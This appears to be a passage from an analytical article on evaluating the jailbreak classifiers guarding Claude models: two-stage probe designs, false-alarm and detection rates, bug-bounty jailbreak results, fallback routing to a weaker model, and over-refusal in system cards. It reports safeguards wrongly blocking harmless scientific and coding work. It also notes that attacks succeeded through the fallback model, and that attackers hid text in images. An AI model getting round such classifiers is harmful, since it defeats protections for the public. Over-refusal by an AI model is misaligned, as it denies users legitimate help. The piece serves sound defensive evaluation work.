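| Separate input and output classifiers (the first design, rebuilt) | 730 | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
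| One classifier that reads the input and answer together | 380 | 150% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage system | 360 | 28% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final two-stage system with a probe | 500 | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 |

Refusals fell by about a third from the first row to the last, and the final system flagged more queries than either of the two designs before it. Its clearest advantage is its lower cost. The systems guarded different Claude models, so small gaps between their refusal rates may partly reflect differences in traffic.

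A serious vulnerability here is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found one such vulnerability in the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours, and nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. One event is weak evidence for ranking the systems, because if the final system were exactly as vulnerable per attempt as the rebuilt first design, a result at least this favorable would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The middle two-stage system is also a reason for caution. No attack in its bounty program matched an unguarded model on all eight questions, but experts outside the program later found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools.

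Neither paper provides a false-alarm rate for images. Cunningham and colleagues do not mention images. Some people who attacked the 2025 prototype hid text in images, but the main results combine all kinds of attack.

### A first stage that is allowed to be wrong

The final system saves computing power by running its larger classifier on only a small part of the traffic. The first stage is a linear probe on Claude's internal activations, which Claude computes anyway while answering, so the probe adds almost no computation. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, evaluates the exchange. The final score is a weighted combination of both scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

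The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Out of a million queries, about 55,000 went to the second classifier and 500 were ultimately flagged. If the probe had blocked queries by itself at that threshold, it would have refused 110 times as many. In the two-stage system, a false alarm from the probe only triggers a run of the second classifier, which the user never notices.

By the expected-cost rule, such cheap false alarms justify a very low threshold, far to the right on the probe's ROC curve. The low threshold is also necessary, because an attack that the probe misses never reaches the second stage:

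detection rate of the system = detection rate of the first stage × detection rate of the second stage on escalated attacks.

If the probe escalates 99% of attacks and the second stage catches 95% of those, the system catches 94%. If the probe escalates only 80%, the system catches at most 80%, however good the second classifier is. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold in the earlier two-stage system so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data.

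The false alarm rates of the two stages multiply in the same way. The probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which flagged about 0.9% of them, or about 0.05% of all exchanges. The second stage would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary traffic, because the 0.9% was measured only on exchanges the probe had already flagged.

They replaced the first stage with a probe to save compute. In the earlier system, the first stage was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. The system therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second stage on all traffic, and the first stage accounted for more than three quarters of that. With a probe, nearly all the remaining compute goes to the 5.5% of traffic that needs a second check.

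The two stages also seem to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the filters, the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than those of two fine-tuned classifiers. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks they used for the comparison, which somewhat inflates the combinations' results, but equal weights worked nearly as well. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often. A low overall refusal rate could hide errors concentrated among scientists, as it did with the first classifiers.

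### What a refusal rate on live traffic measures

A filter's flag rate on live traffic includes caught attacks as well as false alarms. The caught attacks hardly matter for defense B, which blocks 2% of benign inputs, when one input in 1,000 is an attack. They can matter a great deal for a filter that flags only 0.05% of traffic, because attacks have to be rare compared with the flag rate and not just rare in absolute terms. Suppose the filter catches 90% of attacks and flags 500 queries per million:

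| Attacks per million queries | Attacks caught | False alarms | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 491 | 0.049% |
| 100 | 90 | 410 | 0.041% |
| 400 | 360 | 140 | 0.014% |

Anthropic's summary calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on "harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the proportion of all queries refused and doesn't describe any review to identify which were harmless. The true false-alarm rate can hardly be higher than 0.05%, and it could be much lower if many of the flags were correct. Anthropic could estimate it by having people label a sample of the flagged queries.

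Counting misses is much harder, because operators seldom review traffic that a filter passes. This is the problem of partial verification, and the rarity of attacks makes it worse. In the middle row of the table, the filter misses ten attacks and passes about 999,500 queries. A reviewer would have to read about 300,000 of those queries, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding even one missed attack.

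A two-stage system makes the second stage's missed attacks easier to find, because they are among the 54,500 queries per million that the first stage escalates and the second releases. If all ten missed attacks were in that group, reading about 16,000 of those queries would give the same 95% chance. Attacks that the first stage let through would still be mixed in with all other traffic.

Operators therefore pay people to attack the filter, and record how many hours they spend and how many attacks succeed. These tests don't measure the detection rate on real attackers. Stored traffic could add some evidence later. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic to its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that span many requests and partly to identify false positives.

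### Routing flagged requests to a weaker model

Fable 5 falls back to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 for flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for apparent attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and called it a far better experience than a refusal.

The 5% figure counts sessions, which can contain many requests, and includes both correct and mistaken flags. Anthropic did not publish a rate of wrong routing. At 5%, up to 50,000 sessions per million would be affected. If a fallback does a tenth as much harm as a refusal, those sessions would do about as much harm as 5,000 refusals.

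The harm from a fallback depends on the task. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests on Agents' Last Exam in which Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and the pass rate on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 was 17.6%. The overall rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. The five-point gap is only a rough estimate of the loss, because the diverted tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest.

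A comparison on identical tasks avoids this problem. Anthropic releases each model of this class in two forms with the same weights. Fable is available to everyone, while Mythos is for vetted users and has some safeguards relaxed. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that in Anthropic's own results for version 5.1, Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards reacting to tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

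Customers who connect their own software to Fable 5 do not get the fallback automatically, and Anthropic tells them they should configure it themselves. The same false alarm can therefore lead to a slightly worse answer in one product and no answer in another.

Routing also means that correctly detecting an attack may not stop it. Opus 4.8 may still answer the rerouted request, so the outcome depends on whether that model refuses and how much relevant information it can provide. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of version 5.1 ran on the fallback model. If so, an evaluation that counted each fallback as a blocked attack would have missed all of them.

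### Updates that report one error

Anthropic has changed Fable 5's classifiers several times, usually reporting a figure for either missed attacks or false alarms, but not both. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced a cybersecurity classifier that blocked one reported bypass in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only the one technique, which Anthropic had trained the classifier to block. Anthropic said the classifier would also flag harmless coding requests more often, but did not say how much more often.

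In August, Anthropic replaced Fable 5's very broad biology classifier with a retrained one, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic verified that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no detection rate. The company says the classifier became better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. That is plausible after retraining on more detailed rules, but a looser threshold would also reduce fallbacks, so readers need the detection rates before and after the change to check the claim.

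The meaning of "false positive" also varies. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" against attacks that only just get past the classifier. The August announcement counts these blocks as false positives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, excludes them by defining false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". If a classifier blocks 100 harmless requests, 80 of them because of the safety margin, it has 100 false positives by the first definition and 20 by the second, although the same 100 requests are blocked either way.

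Users can report mistakes only if they can see them. Anthropic originally hid one safeguard in Fable 5, aimed at the development of advanced language models, from users. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologized and made the safeguard visible, and that a spokesperson warned of more false positives while Anthropic refined its classifiers.

### What Anthropic's system cards report

A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran before releasing a model. Anthropic's recent cards regularly mention both harmful compliance and over-refusal. According to the card for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, the model refused malicious cybersecurity requests in a coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. When a card reports both results, readers can at least see that the model may have improved partly by becoming stricter.

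Published over-refusal results do not always describe the system that people use. In the September card, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics. Fable 5.1 has the same weights but stricter classifiers in front of it, so its users can get more false alarms than that result suggests. The earlier card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also reported very low over-refusal rates on prompts about usage policy, wellbeing and bias. Fable 5 launched with nearly all biology queries blocked, which those rates do not reflect because the tests covered other subjects.

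The September card's cybersecurity chapter is closer to a proper detector evaluation because it tests Fable 5.1's deployed classifiers for both missed attacks and false alarms. In one test, the classifiers flagged essentially all the harmful examples. In another, they blocked far fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's classifiers had, but more than the classifiers for Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The defensive tasks came from real cybersecurity-related traffic, in sessions that a language model had labeled purely defensive.

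Another test on requests to find software vulnerabilities used traffic sampled through Anthropic's monitoring probes. This sample may leave out requests that the probes did not flag. Fable's first stage is also a probe, and if it misses similar requests, the measured detection rate will be too high.

The card has much less on image inputs. Its multimodal tests appear under capabilities and cover skills such as reading charts. The safety chapters include computer use, in which a model works from screenshots, but have no separate section on harmful or harmless image requests. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 with the same division into two forms. Because the two share an underlying model, running one set of harmless photographs, screenshots and scanned documents through both would show how many extra refusals and fallbacks Fable's safeguards cause on images.
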